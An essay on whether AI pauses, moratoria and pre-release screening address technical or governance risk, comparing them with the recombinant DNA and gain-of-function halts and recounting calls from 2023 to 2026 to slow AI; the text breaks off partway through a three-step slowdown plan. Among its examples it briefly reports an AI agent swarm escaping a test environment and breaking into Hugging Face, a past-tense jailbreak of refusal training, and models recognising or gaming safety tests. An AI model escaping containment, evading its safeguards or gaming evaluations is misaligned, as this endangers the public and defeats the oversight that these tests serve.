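# Do AI pauses, moratoria and pre-release screening address technical or governance risk?

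## Technical risk, governance risk and the claim that pauses confuse them

An AI pause is a temporary stop to the training, research or deployment of artificial intelligence models, whether a company chooses it or a government orders it. A moratorium is a pause that a law or collective agreement imposes until a set date or until stated conditions are met. Pre-release screening is less restrictive. A developer, an outside body or a government examines a model before its release and may hold it back. These measures usually apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

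Campaigners have called for measures to hold back AI since 2023, and by 2026 some heads of AI companies had joined them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, called for a slowdown after a swarm of AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) belonging to the rival developer OpenAI escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Several of his critics shared his concern but doubted that a slowdown was the right response. They argued that such measures confuse a technical problem with a governance problem. The technical problem is that nobody yet knows how to make these systems behave reliably. The governance problem is that nobody has settled who should make decisions about them, on what evidence, and to whom the decision-makers should answer. The strength of this criticism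 depends a good deal on the stage of a model's life cycle at which a measure applies.

### From chips to release

Training a frontier model takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips, which companies run in data centres that need land, electricity and cooling. In pre-training, the stage that uses the most compute, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data. The network is made of simple, connected processing units, and whenever it gets an example wrong, the training program slightly adjusts the strength of the connections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and if costs keep growing at their pace since 2020, the largest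 training runs will cost over a billion dollars by 2027.

Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad abilities but is awkward to use. In post-training, developers refine it with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Much of the practical work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, happens at this stage. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Their tests include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to make the model do harm. They then build filters and tools around the model. The next step is often internal deployment, which is the developer's own use of the model before, or without, public release. Release to outsiders comes last, through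 a website or programming interface, or as a download of the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

| Measure | Where it takes hold | What carries on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on building data centres | Before training, at the supply of compute | Training and use on chips already running; construction in other places |
| Pause in training | Pre-training, and post-training if the terms cover it | Use of existing models; purchases of chips; research that needs little compute |
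| Pause in research | The experiments behind new methods and new models | Use and sale of existing models |
| Pre-release screening | Between testing and release | Training of the next model; often internal deployment of this one |

Most of the practical objections start from the right-hand column. Restricted development can move abroad to places where the restriction does not apply, which is called relocation. Chips, data and ideas can accumulate during a pause, creating an overhang that allows faster progress once the pause ends. A training pause that counts only pre-training compute will probably catch less each year, because improvements in algorithmic efficiency keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report* also attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and extra compute at the time of use, and less to size alone.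 For example, it notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned a model on the outputs of a more powerful one for about $10,000, not counting pre-training.

Screening has the opposite problem, in that it comes late. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, advised in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) checking for dangerous capabilities before staff use a model widely, at the latest, because development and internal use can already endanger the public. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer customers. A check just before release may therefore find a danger that has existed inside the company for some time. In the United States, government review under Executive Order 14409 also applies only to a "covered frontier model", one that meets a classified threshold.

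The design of any pause or moratorium involves an exit condition, which must be met before the halt ends, and verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it.

### Two kinds of risk, and an older three

Technical risk is the risk of harm because nobody yet knows how to make an AI system behave as intended, resist misuse or stay contained, or how to verify that it does. For example, developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have got past this training by putting the request in the past tense. The developers wanted the chatbot to refuse but did not know how to make it do so under every wording, and no law or committee could have told them how.

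Checking whether an AI system is safe is about as hard as building a safe one. Systems in older safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but computer scientists cannot yet supply a reliability figure for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and can make their behaviour in tests unrepresentative. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused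 harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, but it is unclear whether anything other than their scores improved.

Governance risk is the risk that harm will occur because those who could prevent it lack the authority, incentive, information or accountability to do so. Suppose a developer's staff find before launch that a new model leaks private data. They can fix it without new research, but the fix would take a month. A rival is launching next week, so the company releases the model without the fix, and no outside body has the right to see the test results.

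The *International AI Safety Report* separates the two in much the same way. It lists gaps in scientific understanding as one category of challenge, and information asymmetries, market failures and the design of institutions as others. Even if researchers closed every scientific gap, the report notes, policymakers would still lack facts that developers hold. It also finds no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Developers' written commitments on governance look weak too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies. The median score for risk governance was 20%, and seven companies got zero for internal audit. These scores cover only written commitments, and the companies may do more than they have committed to.

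A rough test follows from the definitions. Governance risk is the danger that would remain if engineers knew everything, and technical risk is the danger that would remain if every decision-maker were honest, informed and able to act. Many real cases do not fall clearly into one category.

The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 involved both technical and governance failures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, recount how commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The technical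 problem was that nobody had a brake that could tell real hazards from false alarms well enough to leave on without embarrassment. Governance also failed, because the people who could disable the safeguard had strong reasons to do so and nobody stopped them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash to extend an older classification of AI risks. Analysts at the time mostly divided these risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where people use it unethically, such as by forging videos for political disruption. Both categories describe the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the incentives and pressures people face, so that harm can follow without any malfunction or malice. They illustrate it with a disputed reading of the First World War, in which European railways worked as intended, but their interlocking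 timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Replacing one careless engineer or one malicious user does little to reduce a structural risk.

The older scheme sorts harms by how they come about, while the technical and governance labels sort them by what would have prevented them. A single category in the older scheme can therefore include both technical and governance risks. Making a model resist misuse, for example, is an engineering problem, while controlling access and punishing misuse are jobs for institutions. Accidents also include both kinds of risk, as the Uber case shows. Structural risks are mostly governance risks.

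People still disagree about the older categories. One complaint in the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that negligence falls between accident and misuse and gets overlooked. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied there that people can be heavily blamed for an "accident", as Boeing was over the 737 MAX, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. The term "governance risk" could also be used to avoid blaming anyone. Its definition makes this slightly harder because it starts with those who could have prevented the harm, so anyone applying it has to name them.

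### The critics' argument

No single text contains the whole of the case against pauses on these grounds. Put together from several, it runs:

1. A measure reduces a risk only if it changes what produces the risk.
2. A halt by itself produces neither safety knowledge nor accountable institutions.
3. So a halt leaves both the technical problem and the governance problem in place.

Nearly all the weight rests on premise 2, and different writers have argued for its two halves.

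An early source for the half about safety knowledge is *AI pause will likely backfire*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay written when GPT-4 was the leading model. It argues that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so alignment researchers need to watch real models misbehave, correct them and look again. On this argument, a pause would confine researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, "which we can already align pretty well". That example is now dated because far stronger models exist. Großmann reports that METR called the Hugging Face break-in a misalignment incident, so researchers limited to today's models would still have plenty of misbehaviour to study. A weaker version of the point still seems right to the extent that some faults appear only in models nobody has built yet.

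Großmann, who works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, objects to the condition that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets for ending a pause. The institute, a nonprofit, wants all AI development to stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem. He thinks this will never happen, because human values differ and shift, partly under the influence of AI itself. Even for a fixed set of values, he cites proofs that it is undecidable whether a sufficiently expressive system satisfies a given alignment property on every possible input, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly in all cases. He adds that systems that are each well aligned can still do harm in combination. He concludes that waiting for a solution risks delaying measures that society already needs.

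Großmann grants that the proofs concern worst cases, and they leave open whether engineers can fix a particular fault in a particular system. His argument is therefore a serious objection to a pause that ends when alignment is "solved", but a much weaker one to a pause that ends when, for example, agents can no longer leave their test environment by a known route.

More writers make the half of the claim about institutions. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) treats blocking data centres as a tempting shortcut past the real task, democratic oversight of how AI develops. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, policy advocate Nat Purser asks what Congress would do with the time gained from a proposed federal data-centre moratorium. Emre Kazim, in SiliconANGLE's *Pacing AI won't solve the governance gap* (2026), asks who would determine the correct pace of development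 and who would judge that somebody had crossed the line. Somebody would still have to answer these questions, however long a halt lasted.

In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, argues that companies which profit from selling AI should not be the only ones assessing its risks and deciding how much risk a society should accept. A slowdown that the industry designs and supervises would leave both tasks to those companies. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) records the observation that some of the main signatories of the 2023 public letters on AI risk ran the companies concerned, and so already had the power to pause.

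The alleged confusion has two directions, and they threaten different measures.

One confusion is to treat a question of authority as if a test score could settle it. Suppose a model completes a hazardous laboratory task in 3% of attempts. That figure may be accurate, but it doesn't establish whether 3% is tolerable, who would bear the harm or who had the right to accept that risk on their behalf. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends treating benchmark scores as one part of the evidence for a governance decision, never as final proof of compliance. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) similarly says governance is about "confidence in a decision given evidence, not measurement of a system property". Pre-release screening is the measure most prone to this confusion, because it produces scores that somebody then has to act on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add,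 in AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that restrictions which bypass ordinary lawmaking also bypass democratic accountability.

The other confusion is to treat an unsolved engineering problem as if a prohibition could solve it. Moratoria are the measures most obviously open to this criticism. A ban on training stops new models from appearing where the ban applies, but it does not provide a way to contain existing models or to build the next one safely when the ban lifts.

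It is less clear that advocates of a halt confuse the two kinds of risk. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt relays a large coalition's demand that work on artificial superintelligence stop until there is scientific consensus that it can proceed safely and controllably, with strong public buy-in. That demand sets both a technical and a political condition for resuming work. In the summer of 2026, thousands of employees of AI companies signed a letter, quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, asking the US government to support work on "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. The people making these requests know that there are two problems. The remaining criticism is that the halt they ask for would solve neither, which is a claim about the halt's results rather than its advocates' understanding.

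### The reply, and the premise it denies

Defenders of pauses answer, persuasively, that each kind of risk makes the other worse. Competition among developers is a governance failure. Each might prefer to test for longer, but a company that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. This leaves less time for technical work. On this view, a pause is a governance measure with a technical purpose, because it binds developers who would otherwise hurry and so gives safety research time to catch up.

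Joe Carlsmith's basic case for restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) is that progress in safety takes time, even if AI systems do most of the research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that governments should prepare for a long pause because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, and it may prove very hard. Ramos also supports a pause despite her objections, but her reason is institutional. She wants governments to call it and use the time to build up public expertise and an independent oversight body.

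Anyone who replies this way accepts premise 1 but denies premise 2. Whether premise 2 is true depends largely on what "by itself" means. If it means a halt during which nobody does anything else, premise 2 is true but hardly matters, because no serious proposal looks like that. If it means the kind of halt people actually propose or try, premise 2 is an empirical claim that could be true of some halts and false of others.

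The half of the claim about institutions is easier to refute, because a pause can be designed to create them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" for very large training runs that combines technical containment, tracing of the relevant hardware and a regulator with legal authority. A government that built this system would have a new institution even if it never used the button, whereas a company that only stops a training run and later restarts it does not create one.

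Premise 1 is also weaker than it looks, because a halt can lower risk while it lasts by reducing exposure, even if it leaves every underlying cause untouched. A model that nobody has trained cannot escape a test environment, just as a car with bad brakes harms nobody while it stays in the garage. Critics can reply that the danger returns when the halt ends, perhaps in worse form if there is an overhang, or that it never went away because a rival kept going. Both replies are reasonable, but they limit premise 1 to reductions that outlast the measure. Somebody who thinks catastrophe is close may value a temporary reduction a great deal.

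The reply is incomplete, because showing that competition worsens technical risk does not by itself justify a pause. Competitive pressure did make the car in the Uber crash more dangerous, which is consistent with the reply. But the brake already existed, and extra months of research might have changed nothing as long as the engineers could turn it off and wanted to. A rule about who may disable a safety system would have addressed the problem more directly. A defender of a pause also has to show that the technical work is held back by a lack of time, that researchers would use the extra time for safety, and that rivals would not use it to get ahead.

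Kazim argues that independent inspection can coexist with a market that rewards speed, but that collective restraint would require competitors to act against their market incentives. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir considers the most careful version of the proposal, a conditional slowdown at the frontier with agreed thresholds. He thinks it fails because states don't trust each other, and each would have to slow down now without knowing whether the other had.

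That kind of trust depends partly on engineering. The requirements Zwetsloot and Dafoe list for international norms on AI include a shared definition of the problem, the technical means to monitor agreed limits, and the political means to punish those who break the rules. Governance therefore also depends on technology. If inspectors cannot tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model, an agreement against training it provides little assurance, even if the governments that signed it are sincere.

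### Two questions for any measure

Premise 2 may hold for one measure and fail for another, so testing it means looking at what each measure delivered.

*Did the measure yield safety knowledge or engineering?* The answer is yes only if someone could afterwards do or check something that they could not before. Examples include a fixed fault, a more secure container for agents, or a test that is harder for models to recognise. Discovering a danger also counts as knowledge, but it is different from fixing one, and a screening regime may produce many discoveries and few fixes. Work that the developer would have done anyway, on the same schedule, is not a result of the measure.

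*Did it change who decides, on what evidence and answerable to whom?* A measure can change one of these without changing the others. For example, a government might gain the power to block a release but still rely entirely on the developer's own tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) borrows a demanding standard of answerability from Bovens, a scholar of public accountability: there must be information, debate and judgment before an independent forum that has shown it can enforce its decisions. A developer that voluntarily stops work and publishes its reasons has supplied information, but it is answerable in Bovens's sense only if somebody outside the company can question those reasons and impose consequences if they are poor.

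## Two moratoria in biology: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

Both sides of the AI debate cite two halts in biology. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training appealed to such precedents, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the biologists of the 1970s with keeping research from advancing faster than the understanding of its risks. But the two halts had quite different results, and the restrictions on gain-of-function research have since returned in a stricter form.

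### The deferral of 1974

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, gave up a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. Other laboratories soon asked his colleague Stanley Cohen for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of those requests came from scientists planning the kind of experiment Berg had given up. Worried biologists took the matter to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to chair a committee on it.

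The committee published a letter in *Science* in July 1974. It asked researchers everywhere to defer experiments with the DNA of animal tumour viruses, and experiments that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The deferral was to last until an international conference had assessed the hazards and scientists had procedures for containing them. Nobody could enforce the deferral, and many scientists protested. Still, everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls the deferral the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

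About 150 scientists and some lawyers met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether the deferral should end. They couldn't agree on how dangerous the experiments were. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admit in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that even the limited work done by then had been extremely hard to evaluate. So the participants settled the easier question of how tightly to contain each experiment, given a rough guess at its risk.

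They could use two kinds of barrier. Physical containment uses equipment, building design and careful habits to keep organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses bacteria, and carriers for the new DNA, that cannot survive or spread outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues matched these barriers to experiments roughly as follows.

| Level of risk | Example of an experiment | Safeguards |
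|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from fish, frogs or insects into bacteria | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets; the safest available host and carrier |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure that draws air inwards; hosts and carriers that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
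| High | Modifying an organism that could then cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste; rigorously tested hosts and carriers confined to the laboratory |
| Too high for the time being | Copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, or genes for toxins | None judged adequate, so the experiment should wait |

Some of the grading was educated guesswork. Mammalian DNA ranked as riskier than fish DNA because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses able to infect people. Participants wanted the rules to start strict and loosen as methods improved and estimates of the risk changed.

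Biological containment, the newer idea, meant using bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory, so that a spill would matter much less. At the conference, the scientists realised how much this could reduce the risk. Berg and colleagues thought specially built strains might improve safety "by many orders of magnitude", but told researchers to test them rigorously before relying on them. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, later built a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that needed special nutrients to grow, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, approved it for riskier experiments.

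The deferral therefore helped produce safety engineering. Biologists were already working on weakened strains when the conference met, but the deferral and the rules that followed gave them a strong reason to finish, because without a safe host they could not do many of the experiments they wanted to do.

They learned much less about the hazard itself. In 1975 biologists knew little about whether laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and even less about whether the added DNA would help them. Berg and colleagues asked for research on this and noted that it would need specialists in infection and ecology, because molecular biologists don't usually do such studies. The general deferral ended before anyone had answered the question that prompted it. Biologists went back to work because they thought they could contain the organisms, whatever the danger turned out to be.

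Turning the Asilomar statement into rules took longer than the deferral had. Maxine Singer, one of the conference's organisers, wrote in 1976 that an NIH committee had worked intensively on them for a year and a half. The guidelines that NIH (1976) released that June were binding only on research that it supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), which covered its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. NIH expected others to adopt the guidelines but could not require them to.

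The guidelines have lasted half a century. NIH relaxed them in stages from 1978 as the feared harms failed to appear. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) now proposes replacing them with a policy that covers biohazards in general and has fewer administrative requirements for low-risk work. Compliance would still be a condition of NIH funding, according to NIH's summary of changes (2026).

### What Asilomar left out

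The organisers confined the conference to laboratory safety. They kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, along with questions about who should control the technique and who would benefit from it. Berg later said this was because there was too little time and it was too early to discuss speculative uses. The summary statement says only that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might raise serious problems in the longer term.

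The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the meeting as a watershed in the regulation of the technology, but says its broader implications are controversial. Much of the controversy concerns the meeting's narrow agenda. Within months, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy, and doing so in private. More recently, Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the relations between science and democracy, have argued that experts who define an issue as a technical hazard also make themselves the people qualified to judge it, and that the public then hears about the technology only after the important choices have been made.

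The criticism seems right about authority, but the narrow agenda probably helped the conference succeed. A group of 150 biologists was unlikely to agree on human genetic engineering in a few days, and a meeting that tried might have produced no safety rules.

Public comment and local government supplied some of the missing accountability. NIH took public comments before it issued the guidelines, but it opened its draft environmental impact statement to further comment only after the rules were in force. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further and halted some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a board of local residents, who heard scientists on both sides for several months and then recommended letting the work proceed with safeguards beyond those of NIH. In 1977 the council wrote the recommendations into a local law that also covered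 laboratories without federal funding.

Decisions about risk therefore moved away from individual investigators, who had judged their own experiments before 1974. After 1976 they had to follow an NIH committee's rules if they wanted NIH money. But NIH also promoted the research it was regulating, and much of the expertise behind the rules came from the field being regulated. The Cambridge board came closer to being an independent forum that could question scientists and impose consequences.

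### The gain-of-function pause, 2014 to 2017

In late 2011, the public learned that teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Anthony Fauci, then head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, defended such work by arguing that a pandemic was more likely to start in nature and scientists needed to stay ahead of it. In *The Fauci factor*, an essay for a group that campaigns against the research, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) replies that virology has never predicted a pandemic and that a coronavirus, not flu, caused the next one.

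In October 2014, after a run of accidents at federal laboratories that year, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked scientists who already had grants to pause voluntarily. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects, but that the agency had made exceptions allowing ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS, to resume before the pause ended.

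Meanwhile NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. Its analysts estimated how much worse an escape of an altered strain would be than an escape of the natural one, but they found the data on human error in laboratories too poor to predict how often escapes would happen. A federal advisory board drew on Gryphon's report in 2016 and concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

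Wain-Hobson complains that nobody ever weighed the risks against the supposed benefits. This is partly fair. Gryphon quantified many of the risks but described the benefits only in words, and it left the comparison to others. The pause did produce knowledge, including the discovery that nobody had good figures on laboratory error, but it gave no laboratory a safer way to do the experiments.

The government lifted the ban in December 2017 and added a layer of review before funding, as reported in The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). Under the new framework, a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services would examine proposals for research likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen. The funding agencies decided which proposals to refer to the panel, and they referred only a handful.

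A low count could mean that few proposals were dangerous, which is roughly what the advisory board had led people to expect, or that the agencies failed to refer some that were. The panel could not tell which, because it saw only the cases the agencies referred. Although the framework formally changed who decides, the agencies that wanted to fund the work still controlled the evidence that the panel received.

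### The return of restrictions in 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a new policy within months and a halt in the meantime. NIH said it would end support for "dangerous" gain-of-function projects by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with poor oversight, and suspend the others, according to a notice summarised by the University of Maine. The agencies suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is surprising that it dominated a list meant for the most dangerous experiments. By September 2025 the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025).

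The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), finally released in July 2026, bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it defeat a vaccine or bringing back an extinct pathogen, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that could lead to such an outcome, but without a substantial risk of doing so, counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and agencies may fund it only after a new review body has examined it. An institution that violates the policy can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for life sciences funding for up to five years.

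The new design improves on how the 2017 framework handled referrals. Agencies must send the review body researchers' written declarations about potential gain-of-function research, including declarations that the work is not dangerous. The body may audit up to a quarter of these denials each year. It must also publish an annual report on its recommendations, but it still only makes recommendations, and the funding agencies set it up.

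In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit ban on research that endangers American lives. Scientists are less sure what it bans. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told Huxiu's source that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thinks it is meant to chill all research on infectious disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says the country should invest in facilities and training for doing the work safely, rather than prohibit research that helps to detect and treat illness. Critics of AI pauses will recognise this objection.

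The suspension of 2025 is still in force. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it will end once agencies have published their guidance and the review body exists. Counted from the policy's date of 20 July, the deadlines are 18 October 2026 for the review body and 17 November for the guidance. In 1974 biologists were waiting for a way to contain their organisms, whereas the current suspension depends on administrative steps. These steps will not make the experiments safer unless the reviewers demand changes that the laboratories would not have made themselves.

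### Which moratoria end

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who opposes an indefinite AI pause, divided moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lift and those that become lasting bans. In the first group he put the 1974 deferral of recombinant DNA experiments, the 2014 pause in gain-of-function funding, and a partial US halt to genetic screening in 2013. In the second he put the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, which became a treaty in 1963, and national bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit.

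Barnett worried that an AI pause would last indefinitely. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. He argued that nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, so a government that demanded proof would keep extending the pause.

His examples are messier than the division suggests:

- The 1974 deferral did end within months for most experiments, but some remained off limits, and rules replaced the rest of it.
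- The gain-of-function pause lasted over three years, which is hardly "quickly lifted", and since 2025 it has been moving into the other group. Barnett could not have known this when he wrote.
- The 2013 case was an order from the Food and Drug Administration to one company, 23andMe, to stop selling its health reports. The agency later allowed them back type by type as the company supplied evidence. That looks more like product licensing than a moratorium.
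- The nuclear moratorium collapsed before it became law. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States soon followed, so the treaty of 1963 was a fresh agreement, and it left underground tests legal.
- The bans on cloning and inherited gene editing vary a great deal between countries. In the United States, for instance, no federal law bans human cloning outright, although Congress restricts funding for research on embryos.

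Barnett also mentions Germany, where a three-month halt at older nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident turned into a complete phase-out. This example supports his argument better, although Germany had already legislated for a phase-out in 2002 and had only recently postponed it.

The cases still support a weaker version of his worry, that a temporary halt can return or become permanent for political reasons, but they don't show that an AI pause would last by default. The scientists at Asilomar never proved recombinant DNA safe, and few if any of them believed it was free of risk. They resumed work because they had set themselves a condition they could meet. Much therefore depends on the conditions a pause agreement sets for restarting work.

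### How far the comparison with AI holds

In 1974 relatively few laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments, and many of their leaders could meet in one place. Frontier AI is similar in that only a few companies build the models. But those companies are in rival countries, and a slowdown of the kind Amodei proposed needs cooperation between governments as well as companies, whereas the biologists paused their work without a treaty.

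The biologists also had less to lose by waiting. Homeland Security Newswire argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for market dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Stanford did apply for a patent on the recombinant DNA technique in November 1974, in the middle of the deferral, but the technique had no practical application yet. A biologist who waited a few months risked losing credit for a discovery, whereas an AI company that waits can lose customers and investors. We can learn little about commercial pressure from the gain-of-function pause, because it mostly affected academics on government grants.

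Containment is where the comparison seems weakest to me as an argument for expecting quick results from an AI pause.

The Asilomar participants could borrow air locks and filters that had been used for years in laboratories handling dangerous microbes, and they had a promising new idea in weakened bacteria. AI developers have no comparably reliable container, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 showed. Testing one is also harder, because an AI agent can try one route after another and may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a weakened bacterium may mutate but does not search for a way out. A pause could still give engineers time to build better containers, but they would start with less proven methods than the biologists had.

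Public funding mattered in both biological cases because the US government could attach rules to its grants or stop paying. This leverage covered only the research it funded. The government concedes in a footnote to the 2026 policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research, including privately funded work, would take further legislation. Private companies fund most frontier AI development, so a government that wanted to pause it would have few grants to withhold and would need a law, or control over something else developers depend on, such as chips. Grants also give officials advance notice, because scientists have to describe an experiment before receiving money for it, whereas a company that trains a model on its own chips has no such reason to tell anyone beforehand.

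## Calls to slow AI training: the 2023 letter and the appeals of 2026

The biologists of 1974 postponed their experiments because a committee of their peers asked them to. AI developers have received similar requests since March 2023, at first mostly from outsiders and later from their own employees and chief executives. The request also changed, from a complete stop of at least six months to slower progress with no set end. Some objections to the first version apply less strongly to the second.

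### From a six-month stop to a slower pace

In late March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. They proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Over a thousand people signed at first, including Elon Musk, and many thousands more signed later.

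No leading developer paused, so we have no evidence about what the laboratories would have done with six months. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. The letter's effect on who makes decisions about AI is hard to separate from the year's other events. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, but many other people had also been asking for rules, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The institute tried again later that year with a letter against superintelligence, which had over 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it.

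The next appeal came on 28 July 2026, when 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei signed it, as did Anthropic's co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. The signatories were worried about automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. In a passage quoted by the software developer Reece (2026), they wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight.

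The signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. This was a much smaller request than a pause, and their employers had little reason to object. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed slowing down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The next day, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter.

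Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of development. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. His plan has three steps:

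1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
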